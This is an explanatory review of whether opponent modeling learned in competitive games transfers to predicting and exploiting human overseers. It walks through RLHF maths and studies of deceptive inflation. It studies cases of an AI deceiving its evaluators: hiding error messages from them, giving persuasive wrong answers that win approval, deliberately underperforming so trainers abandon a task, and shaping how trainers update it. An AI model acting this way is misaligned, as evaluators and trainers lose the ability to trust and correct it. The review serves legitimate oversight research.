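# Whether opponent modeling learned in competitive training transfers to modeling human overseers

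## Opponent modeling, overseers and what transfer would mean

Opponent modeling is the prediction of another player's beliefs, plans or next move from what that player has done so far. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the term to chess and other competitive games, though many researchers now use it for any agent. Developers increasingly train language models in games and debates where winning depends on this sort of prediction. These models also have overseers, the people who evaluate, use and train them. AI safety researchers don't yet know whether practice against opponents also makes a model better at predicting its overseers and exploiting their mistakes. Many of the safeguards on a model's behavior depend at some point on human judgment, and a model that could predict where that judgment fails could win approval for bad work.

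In the party game Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves and know each other. The other four are villagers, and one of them, the Seer, learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. Every day the survivors each speak once and then vote to execute somebody. The villagers win if they kill both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on Werewolves and two other games with hidden roles. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models, then played for a reward that depended on whether its side won. Its win rate in the three games against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model from Google, rose from 33% to 81%. When it played on the majority side,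 82% of its votes were for a hidden player, up from 41%. When it had something to hide, it accused a player it knew to be innocent in about a third of its speeches, twice the earlier rate.

Suppose a company turns this model into an assistant, and a person reads two of its answers and marks the better one. The rater is not playing Werewolves but, like a villager, has limited information and has to reach a verdict from the model's words. The model might carry over a general ability to work out what a reader does and doesn't know, or it might carry over a stock of accusations and phrasings that worked on Gemma and may or may not work on people. Or the only relevant thing it gained from the games might be tidier sentences. The experiments by He and colleagues cannot settle this because no people took part in the games and there was no human evaluation.

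### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then rambles on about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A comparable model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Web text also contains negotiations, poker advice, courtroom drama and people complaining about each other's reasoning, so pretraining exposes a model to a good deal of human error before competitive training begins.

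Most of the later stages use reinforcement learning. The model tries something, a number called the reward scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and after many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold, without ever being given that rule. For a language model, each attempt is a piece of text. Training can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, and this limit matters a great deal for transfer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed in the same way, so the reward stayed flat until the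 developers taught the model the right format by example.

The reward can come from people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose method later systems followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Lambert warns that the reward model is at best an approximation of what people want, and that a language model trained too hard against it will drift toward answers that the reward model overrates.

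In other cases, the reward comes from an outcome that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or the result of a game. Werewolves is one example. It is also competitive training, meaning reinforcement learning in which one player's reward falls, wholly or in part, as another's rises. Mathematics problems are a useful comparison because their answers are equally checkable but they involve no opponent.

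In self-play, a common form of competitive training, the model plays against copies of itself. Self-play produced the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo. *SPIRAL* (2025) applied it to two-player language games and found that self-play kept improving the models' reasoning, while training against a fixed opponent failed. He and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their self-play runs collapsed after about 90 updates, and training a single player against a fixed Gemma model worked best. Either way, the model meets a narrow range of opponents, only itself or only Gemma, and never plays against a person.

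Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. It overlaps with opponent modeling, but a player can predict an opponent's moves without it. For example, someone who notices that an opponent has played "rock" nine times out of ten can predict the next move without considering the opponent's beliefs. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) argues that a language model may likewise win by picking up on how often an opponent does something, so its winnings alone don't show that it has inferred what the opponent believes. Inspecting the model may not help much either. Albrecht and Stone distinguish explicit models, which output a readable, checkable prediction, from implicit ones, where knowledge of the other player is mixed into the rules for choosing a move. Training on wins and losses doesn't require a network to store that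 knowledge in a separate, readable form.

### Skill, knowledge and tendency

At least three different things could pass from games to overseers, and the evidence for each is different.

A model could learn a general skill of inferring beliefs from behavior. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, call the game version of this skill "social reading", which means working out hidden roles from public talk and votes. They distinguish it from "social influence", which is getting other players to change their votes. If social reading is a general skill, it should transfer fairly well beyond games, because a confused user's writing also shows signs of their confusion.

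A model could instead learn how one kind of player errs. Early chess programs assumed a faultless opponent, but programmers later found that a program could do better if it used knowledge of a real player's limitations. Such knowledge is valuable because it is specific to that player. The runs by He and colleagues contain a likely example. When the trained model played the hidden side, its results improved a lot against Gemma, its training opponent, but not at all against a model it had not faced in training. The researchers suggested that its deception had adapted to Gemma. Knowledge of Gemma's weaknesses would help with people only where they have the same weaknesses. They may share some, since Gemma learned from human writing, but this would have to be shown for each weakness.

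Transfer could also involve the tendency to use the skill or the knowledge. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B predicted about 97% of the moves correctly, but its own play fell 0.97 points per round short of the best possible, compared with 1 point for random play. A simple learning program that predicted about as well fell only 0.08 points short. The gap between understanding others and acting on that understanding also appears in newer models. In *EnactToM* (2026), a test in which agents must decide whom to tell what, seven models averaged 45% on questions about others' beliefs in the hard tasks, and none could complete those tasks reliably.

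With overseers, tendency also includes something like an inclination to exploit them. A model might correctly predict that a rater will not check its references and still give genuine ones. Whether it does so depends on its instructions and the rest of its training. The transfer question is therefore mainly about skill and knowledge, which determine what a model could do to an overseer if it acquired the inclination from another source.

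A high win rate doesn't show whether an agent has learned to model opponents in general or only what works on the opponent it trained against. The forum essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* uses CoinRun to illustrate the general problem. In this video game, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running right. The reward had selected for both "go to the coin" and "go right", because both had worked in training. Rewarding wins at Werewolves likewise selects for both "work out what the others believe" and "say what works on Gemma", and only testing against a different opponent can distinguish the two.

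### Evaluators, users and trainers

"Overseer" covers three roles, and what reaches the model from each of them is quite different.

A user is the closest equivalent to a fellow player in Werewolves, where evidence about each player builds up turn by turn. The model reads the user's messages, replies, and can adjust to the user's response within the same conversation.

In ordinary RLHF, the model never reads anything the evaluator writes. The evaluator's scores affect the network only in aggregate, through a reward model and many thousands of comparisons, so the model can't study one evaluator as it would study an opponent in a game. It can learn what evaluators have in common, including the mistakes they share. It might also infer what the evaluator wants from general knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) points out that a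 model with some awareness of its situation can learn to model its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and aim directly at the grader's verdict. But a grader is often a program used in place of a person, and a model may predict the program well and still predict the person badly.

A trainer picks the data, the games and the rewards, and decides which version of the model to keep. The trainer's effect on the model is a change to its weights. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes the computations inside the network, and that the finished network need not have reward as a goal at all. A model has little chance to observe how a trainer reacts, so most of what it could know about trainers has to come from pretraining text or from documents in its prompt.

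One person can fill all these roles, as when a user clicks a thumbs-down button and a developer later trains on the clicks. But given the differences between the roles, if a skill from games transfers at all, it seems most likely to transfer to conversation with users and least likely to transfer to the trainer's decisions. This is a guess based on how the interactions are structured, and nobody has measured it.

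### The criterion for transfer

Transfer from competitive training to overseers means that a model gets better at predicting or exploiting people it never trained against, by more than equal training without an opponent would have achieved. Take two copies of one model. Train the first competitively and give the second the same amount of reinforcement learning on, say, mathematics problems. If *P* is a measure of success with a fresh group of people, the transfer is

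*T* = *P*(competitive) − *P*(no opponent),

and the claim is that *T* is greater than zero. The experiment itself needs more conditions than these two, but the subtraction is the heart of it.

The second copy is needed because training improves many things at once. In the study by He and colleagues, imitating winning turns raised the win rate from 33% to 57% before any reinforcement learning, and cut incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%. Human raters would presumably also prefer the more coherent model. Someone who compared it only with the untrained model might credit opponent modeling with a gain that came from clearer speech. The people have to be new for a similar reason, since a model that has absorbed the habits of its own raters may have learned nothing about anyone else.

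Prediction and exploitation need separate measures. Riemer and colleagues score prediction by the distance between the moves a model forecasts and the moves its partner makes. They score how well the model uses its predictions by regret, the total difference over all rounds between the best achievable reward and the reward the model obtained. For a human evaluator, the first measure could be how often the model correctly forecasts which of two answers the evaluator will choose. Exploitation is harder to measure because it requires approval to rise while the quality of the work does not, and checking this requires knowing the true quality. A gain in prediction alone can be harmless or even welcome. Albrecht and Stone, for example, mention a chess tutor that models a student's play to point out the weak spots.

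Several kinds of evidence bear on the question indirectly: theory about when competition rewards a model of the opponent, experiments with artificial opponents, games against people, debates before a judge, training on human approval, and observations of the most capable models. Some studies come close to a direct test. Zhang and colleagues found that human observers rated their trained players as more persuasive and strategically competent, but those ratings don't show that the players could predict the observers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to compete for an audience's approval and found that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, but their audiences were simulated. No study has yet tested transfer directly by comparing matched training runs and evaluating the resulting models with real people.

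## When competition rewards a model of the opponent

Competition does not always reward a player for modeling the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings equal the other's losses. John von Neumann proved that each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees the highest average payoff they can secure against every possible opponent. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) calls this property "unbeatability". Two such strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. A player can use an equilibrium strategy against any opponent without knowing anything about them.

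### Safety and exploitation in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first player shows heads with probability *p* and the opponent with probability *q*, the first player's average payoff per round is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

At *p* = 0.5 the first bracket is zero, so an even mix of heads and tails earns 0 against any opponent. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this opponent, is to show heads every time, which earns 0.2 a round. A player who sticks to the even mix forfeits that 0.2. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the forfeited amount for any such game as the best response's payoff minus the payoff that equilibrium guarantees.

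If the opponent shifts to 40% heads, always playing heads loses an average of 0.2 points a round. An opponent who notices the pattern and shows only tails wins a full point every round. Exploiting an opponent therefore works only while the model of that opponent is right. *StratFormer* (2026) warns that a best response to an inaccurate model can be highly exploitable.

Suppose the opponent either still shows 60% heads or has caught on and shows only tails. If the first player has confidence *c* in the 60% model, always-heads earns 0.2*c* − (1 − *c*) on average, which is positive only if *c* is above 5/6. Poker programmers face the same choice on a larger scale. One technique they use, the restricted Nash response, solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with some probability and plays freely the rest of the time. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust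 Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) treats that probability as a measure of confidence in the model. In matching pennies, the technique produces the even mix up to a confidence of 5/6 and always-heads above it. Poker has many strategies in between, so a player can take a small risk to exploit the opponent slightly.

Reinforcement learning strengthens opponent modeling only if the training opponents have exploitable habits and keep them long enough for the learner to benefit. Against an opponent who already plays the even mix, every strategy earns 0, so the reward doesn't favor strategies that predict the opponent's moves.

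### More players, hidden information and shared interests

Hidden information alone doesn't remove the guarantee. *StratFormer* computes a near-exact equilibrium for a small game with 936 information sets, each a situation as seen by a player who can't see everything. But hidden information gives a player more ways to exploit an opponent, because what a bet reveals about someone's cards depends on how they bet with good and bad hands, and a weak player's habits may be far from equilibrium.

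The guarantee fails when the players' interests partly overlap. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Each gets 2 if they meet at that friend's favorite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they end up apart. Going to the opera together is an equilibrium, and so is going to football together. If each friend follows the equilibrium they like best, they end up apart and get 0. Either could have secured an average of 2/3 by choosing their own favorite one time in three. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that in coordination games generally, both players can choose an equilibrium strategy and still get less than they could have guaranteed alone. The same problem can arise in zero-sum games with more than two players, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum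 game when a dummy third player absorbs the other two's gains and losses.

The friends need to predict each other or share a convention, such as taking turns. The rules of the game don't determine the convention, so a player has to learn it from the people who follow it. An agent that has played only with copies of itself may settle on conventions that no human shares. Researchers ran into this problem in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game.

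Communication also changes the value of prediction. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can ignore everything the opponent says and keep the guarantee. Listeners have a reason to listen when their interests overlap with the speaker's, as in a negotiation, or when they need information to choose a side, as the villagers do in Werewolves. A speaker can then benefit from predicting what each listener will believe. Conversation with a user is more like these games than like matching pennies.

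### What different opponents teach

The payoffs are only half of the matter, because the same game can teach quite different things depending on who sits on the other side. A fixed opponent teaches the least about opponents in general. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) point out that a learner can treat an opponent with an unchanging strategy as part of the world. If the opponent takes action *o* in state *s* with probability π(*o* | *s*), then the chance that the learner's action *a* leads to a new state *s′* is simply an average over what the opponent might do:

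*T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = Σ*ₒ* π(*o* | *s*) *T*(*s*, *a*, *o*, *s′*).

The learner can estimate the left-hand side from experience, as it would estimate the effect of wind on a ball, without representing the opponent separately.

The researchers showed this problem in a simple soccer game on a six-by-nine grid, where a goal was worth one point. The opponent had an offensive mode and a defensive mode. An agent trained only against the defensive mode averaged 0.504 points against it but −0.272 against the offensive mode. An agent trained only against the offensive mode did much better, averaging 0.897 points against that mode and 0.480 against the defensive one. So what an agent learns from a single opponent may or may not work against another.

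The DRON system had a separate part of its network for statistics about the opponent's recent moves. Against an opponent that picked a mode at random for each game, DRON averaged about 0.87 points when the opponent played offensively, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary network. The two networks did about equally well against the defensive mode. Also training DRON to predict the opponent's next action or current mode made little difference, so the agent could use information about its opponent without producing an explicit forecast.

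He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues also tested DRON on records of human play. In quiz bowl, players hear a trivia question read aloud and may interrupt to answer, scoring 10 points if right and −5 if wrong. The agent had to decide when to buzz, given how many questions its opponent had answered, how early the opponent usually buzzed and how often the opponent was wrong. The better version of DRON averaged 1.29 points per question, compared with 0.95 for a network that treated opponents as part of the world and 0.80 for one that ignored them. It gained most against cautious players, because it learned to wait for more clues. This is opponent modeling of real people, but the three statistics describe players' habits and contain little information about their beliefs. Because the games came from logs, the players also could not adapt to the agent.

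A diverse pool of opponents gives a learner more reason to work out whom it is facing. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen habits. They received no label identifying their opponent. In a separate run against only the simple players, an agent learned to work out an opponent's habits and move to a best response within a single game.

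When the researchers gave the agents the opponent's identity at the start, or removed the random players, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents develop this sort of inference only when they need it. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured cooperation rather than prediction, but it fits the soccer result. The variety of opponents in training may therefore matter more for transfer to overseers than how hard the agent has to compete.

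Competition may not be necessary for learning to model other agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents would do next as they searched small grid worlds for objects. ToMnet only observed these agents. In one test, an agent saw its favorite object, walked away, and could not see the object swap places with another. ToMnet predicted that the agent would return to the old spot, as though it had learned that others can hold false beliefs. It made similar predictions even when its training had included no such swaps. ToMnet could also predict the behavior of individual agents it had never seen, but it did better with the kinds of agent it had trained on. A network trained on agents that act almost deterministically did worse on agents that act more randomly, while training on both kinds solved the problem.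 Human evaluators would be a new kind of agent for a model trained only on game-playing programs.

In self-play with shared weights, a single network plays both sides. To predict its opponent, it only needs to compute what it would do with the opponent's cards, which it already does when it plays the other seat. It faces only one kind of opponent at any moment, so it gains little reward from learning to tell players apart. In a zero-sum game, training that teaches one side to exploit a habit also teaches the other side to drop it, so the habits worth modeling tend to disappear. Self-play may still improve reasoning, as SPIRAL found, without improving predictions about anybody else. Such a network would predict people well where they behave as it does, which may be often for a model pretrained on human text. Its predictions would be worse where people know less than it does, get tired or care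 about something else.

An opponent that learns is harder to exploit by memorizing its habits, because those habits change in response. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had pairs of naive learners play repeated matching pennies. A naive learner improves its own strategy as if the other player's strategy were fixed, even though the other player is also learning. With exactly calculated updates, none of the pairs reached an even mix of heads and tails in 50 training runs. They learned nearly deterministic strategies that the right counter-strategy could easily beat, and their payoffs swung widely.

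### Opponent shaping

A player who knows that the opponent is learning can try to influence what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced it with a method called LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' strategy settings, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the total payoffs they can expect. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

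*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, a small move of size η in the direction that most improves the opponent's own payoff. That direction depends on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can adjust θ₁ partly to influence the opponent's next step.

Pairs of LOLA learners reached the even mix of heads and tails in matching pennies almost every time. Foerster and colleagues suggest this may be because each learner anticipated that if it exploited the other now, it would be easier to exploit after the next update. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, mostly by cooperating and answering defection with defection. When a LOLA learner played a naive learner, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive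 learner −1.54.

Shaping also requires a correct model of how the opponent learns. Basic LOLA has direct access to the opponent's parameters and assumes the opponent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) shows that this assumption makes the method inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including another LOLA learner. In a game about collecting colored coins, LOLA agents with direct access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own color, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. When they had to infer each other's strategies from behavior, the figure was about 60%.

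Later systems need less information. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a rule called DUOS that revises an agent's strategy after each match, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Against DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner went from cooperating in about half the rounds to 93% of them, while DUOS itself cooperated in only 16%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so the shaping came from how DUOS changed its play over time. The researchers then used the same rule, without retraining, in two other games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, where it came third and fifth of seven methods. Rules trained on those games scored higher. Some shaping skill may therefore carry over between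 simple games, though only against other algorithms so far.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, played games of 20 rounds, and each move was a single word fragment such as "H" or "T". One copy was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, to maximize its total reward across those games, and its prompt contained a running count of past outcomes. After training, the pairs averaged the following payoffs per round.

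| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, the opponent would have scored nearly a point more per round by choosing at random. In Stag Hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to cooperate, the shaper helped its opponent as much as itself. In a control experiment, one ordinary learner received a count of past outcomes within each game but no reward for longer-term results. It gained nothing in matching pennies or the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that the shaper's advantage came from being rewarded for results across its opponent's updates.

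In matching pennies, pairs of ordinary learners settled into fixed patterns at the usual learning rate, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth for that game. This weakens the result, because a slower opponent may be easier to steer. They also evaluated each shaper only with the partner it had trained against, and when they varied the opponent's starting habits, they trained a new shaper for each variation. The experiments show that a small language model can learn to shape a particular learner, but not whether it learns anything about learners in general. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has since extended a different shaping method to models that negotiate in ordinary language with private information, a setting closer to conversation.

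### When the other player is a trainer

Shaping matters for oversight because trainers also learn, and they change a model's training in response to its behavior. A model that could predict these responses might behave in ways that lead to the changes it favors. For instance, it might do badly at a task so that developers give up on training it on that task. To do this, the model would have to predict how its current behavior affects later training, not just the next verdict.

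ShapeLLM's design suggests when training would reward such behavior. The shaper's reward covered five updates of its opponent, so a move that lost points early on could still increase its total reward once the opponent had changed. In RLHF, as Garcia Segura and colleagues note, developers typically treat each answer as a separate episode with an immediate reward, so the model gets no reward for how an answer affects the trainer's later decisions. The model is then in the position of the naive learner, and the trainer, who watches it across many updates and adjusts the rewards, is closer to the shaper. This could change if developers began to reward agents for results over weeks or months in which the trainers were also revising their methods. A model might also carry shaping over from games into a setting that doesn't reward it, but the ShapeLLM experiments don't show how likely that is,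 since no shaper faced an opponent it hadn't trained with.

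## The human evaluator as a player in the training game

RLHF already resembles a game. The model produces an answer, a person with limited time and information approves of it or doesn't, and the approval becomes the model's reward. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) compares the person to a principal who delegates a task to an agent. An AI system's output can look competent without being accurate, so the person has to check it. An evaluator who can't check has to judge the answer by how it looks, and a model can then gain approval by making its answers look better without making them more accurate.

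The essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argues that a powerful enough model trained on human feedback would understand its evaluators' psychology. It would then have an incentive to "play the training game", which means doing whatever earns high ratings. But the standard mathematics of RLHF shows that a model can exploit its evaluators without understanding them.

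### What the training objective rewards

Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to some prompt, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. Let π₀(*y*) be the answer's probability under a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

E[*r*(*y*)] − β *D*(π, π₀).

The first term is the average reward. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers want this penalty. Without it, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time, and models trained on reward alone lose fluency and variety.

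At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. For this to hold, *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every answer, which gives

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt toward reward. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

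Suppose a model can answer a question with either a correct but plain answer, which evaluators approve of 60% of the time, or a wrong but persuasive one, which they approve of 80% of the time. With β at 0.1, training has the following effect.

| Answer | Approval | Probability before | π₀ exp(*r*/β) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.6 | 80% | 323 | 35% |
| Wrong, persuasive | 0.8 | 20% | 596 | 65% |

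Average approval rises from 0.64 to 0.73, so a developer who tracks only approval will see an improvement, while the share of correct answers falls by more than half. The penalty restrains the model somewhat, because a policy that always gave the persuasive answer would get 0.8 in approval but lose about 0.16 for divergence, for a net of about 0.64, the same as before training. Halving β would raise the share of persuasive answers to 93%, and raising β to 1 would limit it to 23%. In practice the penalty may matter less than these figures suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early.

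This calculation includes only the evaluator's two approval rates, not what the evaluator believes, knows or overlooks. The trained policy exploits the evaluator's mistake without needing to represent an evaluator. Apart from the penalty, the policy is a best response to a fixed evaluator. Very different motives can also produce the behavior that training rewards, as the CoinRun example showed and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally.

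Training on approval does not necessarily improve a model's predictions of people either. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used 120 pairs of models to compare how well models predicted human choices in games before and after alignment training. As its title indicates, the training made the models less descriptive of what people do.

A real network answers a vast range of prompts and can't store separate odds for each one. It has to learn something more general, which might be "sound confident" or might be "work out what this reader will check". Practice in games could make the second easier to learn. It could also change π₀. If earlier competitive training had doubled the persuasive answer's starting probability to 40%, the same round of RLHF would raise it to 83% instead of 65%. The difference would be larger still for a kind of persuasion the model had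 learned only in games, because without them its probability would start at zero and RLHF couldn't raise it.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

The example takes the evaluators' mistake as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives such mistakes from what evaluators can't see. In its model, the AI system observes everything that happens while it works, but the evaluator sees only a partial record, such as a log file. The same events always produce the same record. The evaluator doesn't know the policy that produced the records, but forms a belief from each one about what happened. When comparing two records, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher expected value, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Lang and colleagues call this model optimistic because real people make further errors.

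Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as though the evaluator had seen everything. Even with unlimited data, it therefore rewards how good the events look. Call the average true value of a policy's work *J* and the average value the evaluator perceives *J*ₒ. On some occasions the evaluator overestimates the work, and on others they underestimate it. If *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the average sizes of these two errors, then

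*J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, *E*⁺ and *J*ₒ are both higher, so the model looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, *E*⁻ and *J* are both lower, so the model reassures the evaluator in a way that makes its work worse.

Their main theorem is that when RLHF and the true objective favor different policies, the policy RLHF favors must show at least one of the two failures. This follows from the equation above. If a policy has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, then its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be higher, so either *E*⁺ is higher or *E*⁻ is lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation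 error favors it by at least as much as its true value falls short.

Lang and colleagues illustrate each failure with an agent that installs software. In one case, the agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. An evaluator who sees no message about the second of two packages may suspect a hidden failure, or may assume that the agent never tried to install it. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide its errors. In the other case, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can choose to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is too suspicious when there is no message, the agent learns to print the log.

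The theorem doesn't establish how often or how much the two objectives diverge. It also doesn't require the policy to contain a model of the evaluator's beliefs, since the reward already reflects them. *RLHS* (2025) adds that the setting leaves out harm that appears only after the interaction, such as when a user acts on bad advice.

An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned ideally would remove the gap between *J*ₒ and *J*, because they would know how often this agent hides errors and would discount a clean log accordingly. The failures therefore depend on the evaluator modeling the AI system poorly, whether or not the AI system models the evaluator well. Lang and colleagues regard the ideal evaluator as unrealistic. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) offers a less hopeful comparison to Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender chooses how to reveal information and a perfectly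 rational receiver interprets it. The sender can still steer the receiver's decisions, because the best strategy rarely reveals everything. Human raters, who don't know the policy, are in a worse position than that receiver.

Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator couldn't see. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes simply training the reward model on only the part of the record that the evaluator saw. Lang and colleagues prove that even an exact account of the evaluator's beliefs can leave the true objective ambiguous. They tested a correction with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the software examples. The agent learned the best policy in three of them but kept hiding errors in the fourth. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's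 choices contained no information about how bad they considered the suppression.

### Who the players are in formal models

Researchers have also modeled human feedback as a formal game, with players, payoffs and an equilibrium. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common formulation has two players, usually two policies, with human preference as the payoff.

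Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, have both policies answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. The goal is a policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of *P*(π ≻ π′),

where *P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer π's answer to the answer from π′. At equilibrium, this policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival.

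This approach helps when preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example in which a third of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of them therefore prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each answer a single score, so it can't represent this pattern, and the answer it scores highest depends on which comparisons are in the data. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

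Pásztor and colleagues have the policies take turns instead. A leader answers first, and a follower reads the answer and tries to write one that people will prefer. The leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on, while the follower learns to revise. The follower could also improve answers from models it had not trained with. This is some evidence that the follower's skill transfers to new partners, but not that it transfers to new evaluators.

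Both methods count as competitive training, but the rival's answer affects the reward only through the evaluator's comparison, so a policy gains mostly from predicting what the evaluator will prefer. Competition also doesn't correct the evaluator's mistakes. If most people in the earlier example prefer the persuasive but wrong answer, the equilibrium policy without a divergence penalty gives that answer every time.

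People are players in some other formulations. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labelers who misreport their preferences to pull the model toward their own views. They compete for this influence with other labelers who hold different views.

### How an evaluator differs from an opponent

Unlike a zero-sum opponent, an evaluator usually gains nothing from the model's loss, and both do well when a correct answer wins approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the fully cooperative case, in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Even there, a perfectly aligned assistant sometimes does best by limiting what the person sees, for instance when complete information would lead the person to make more mistakes. A model that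 withholds information from an evaluator may therefore be treating them as a partner.

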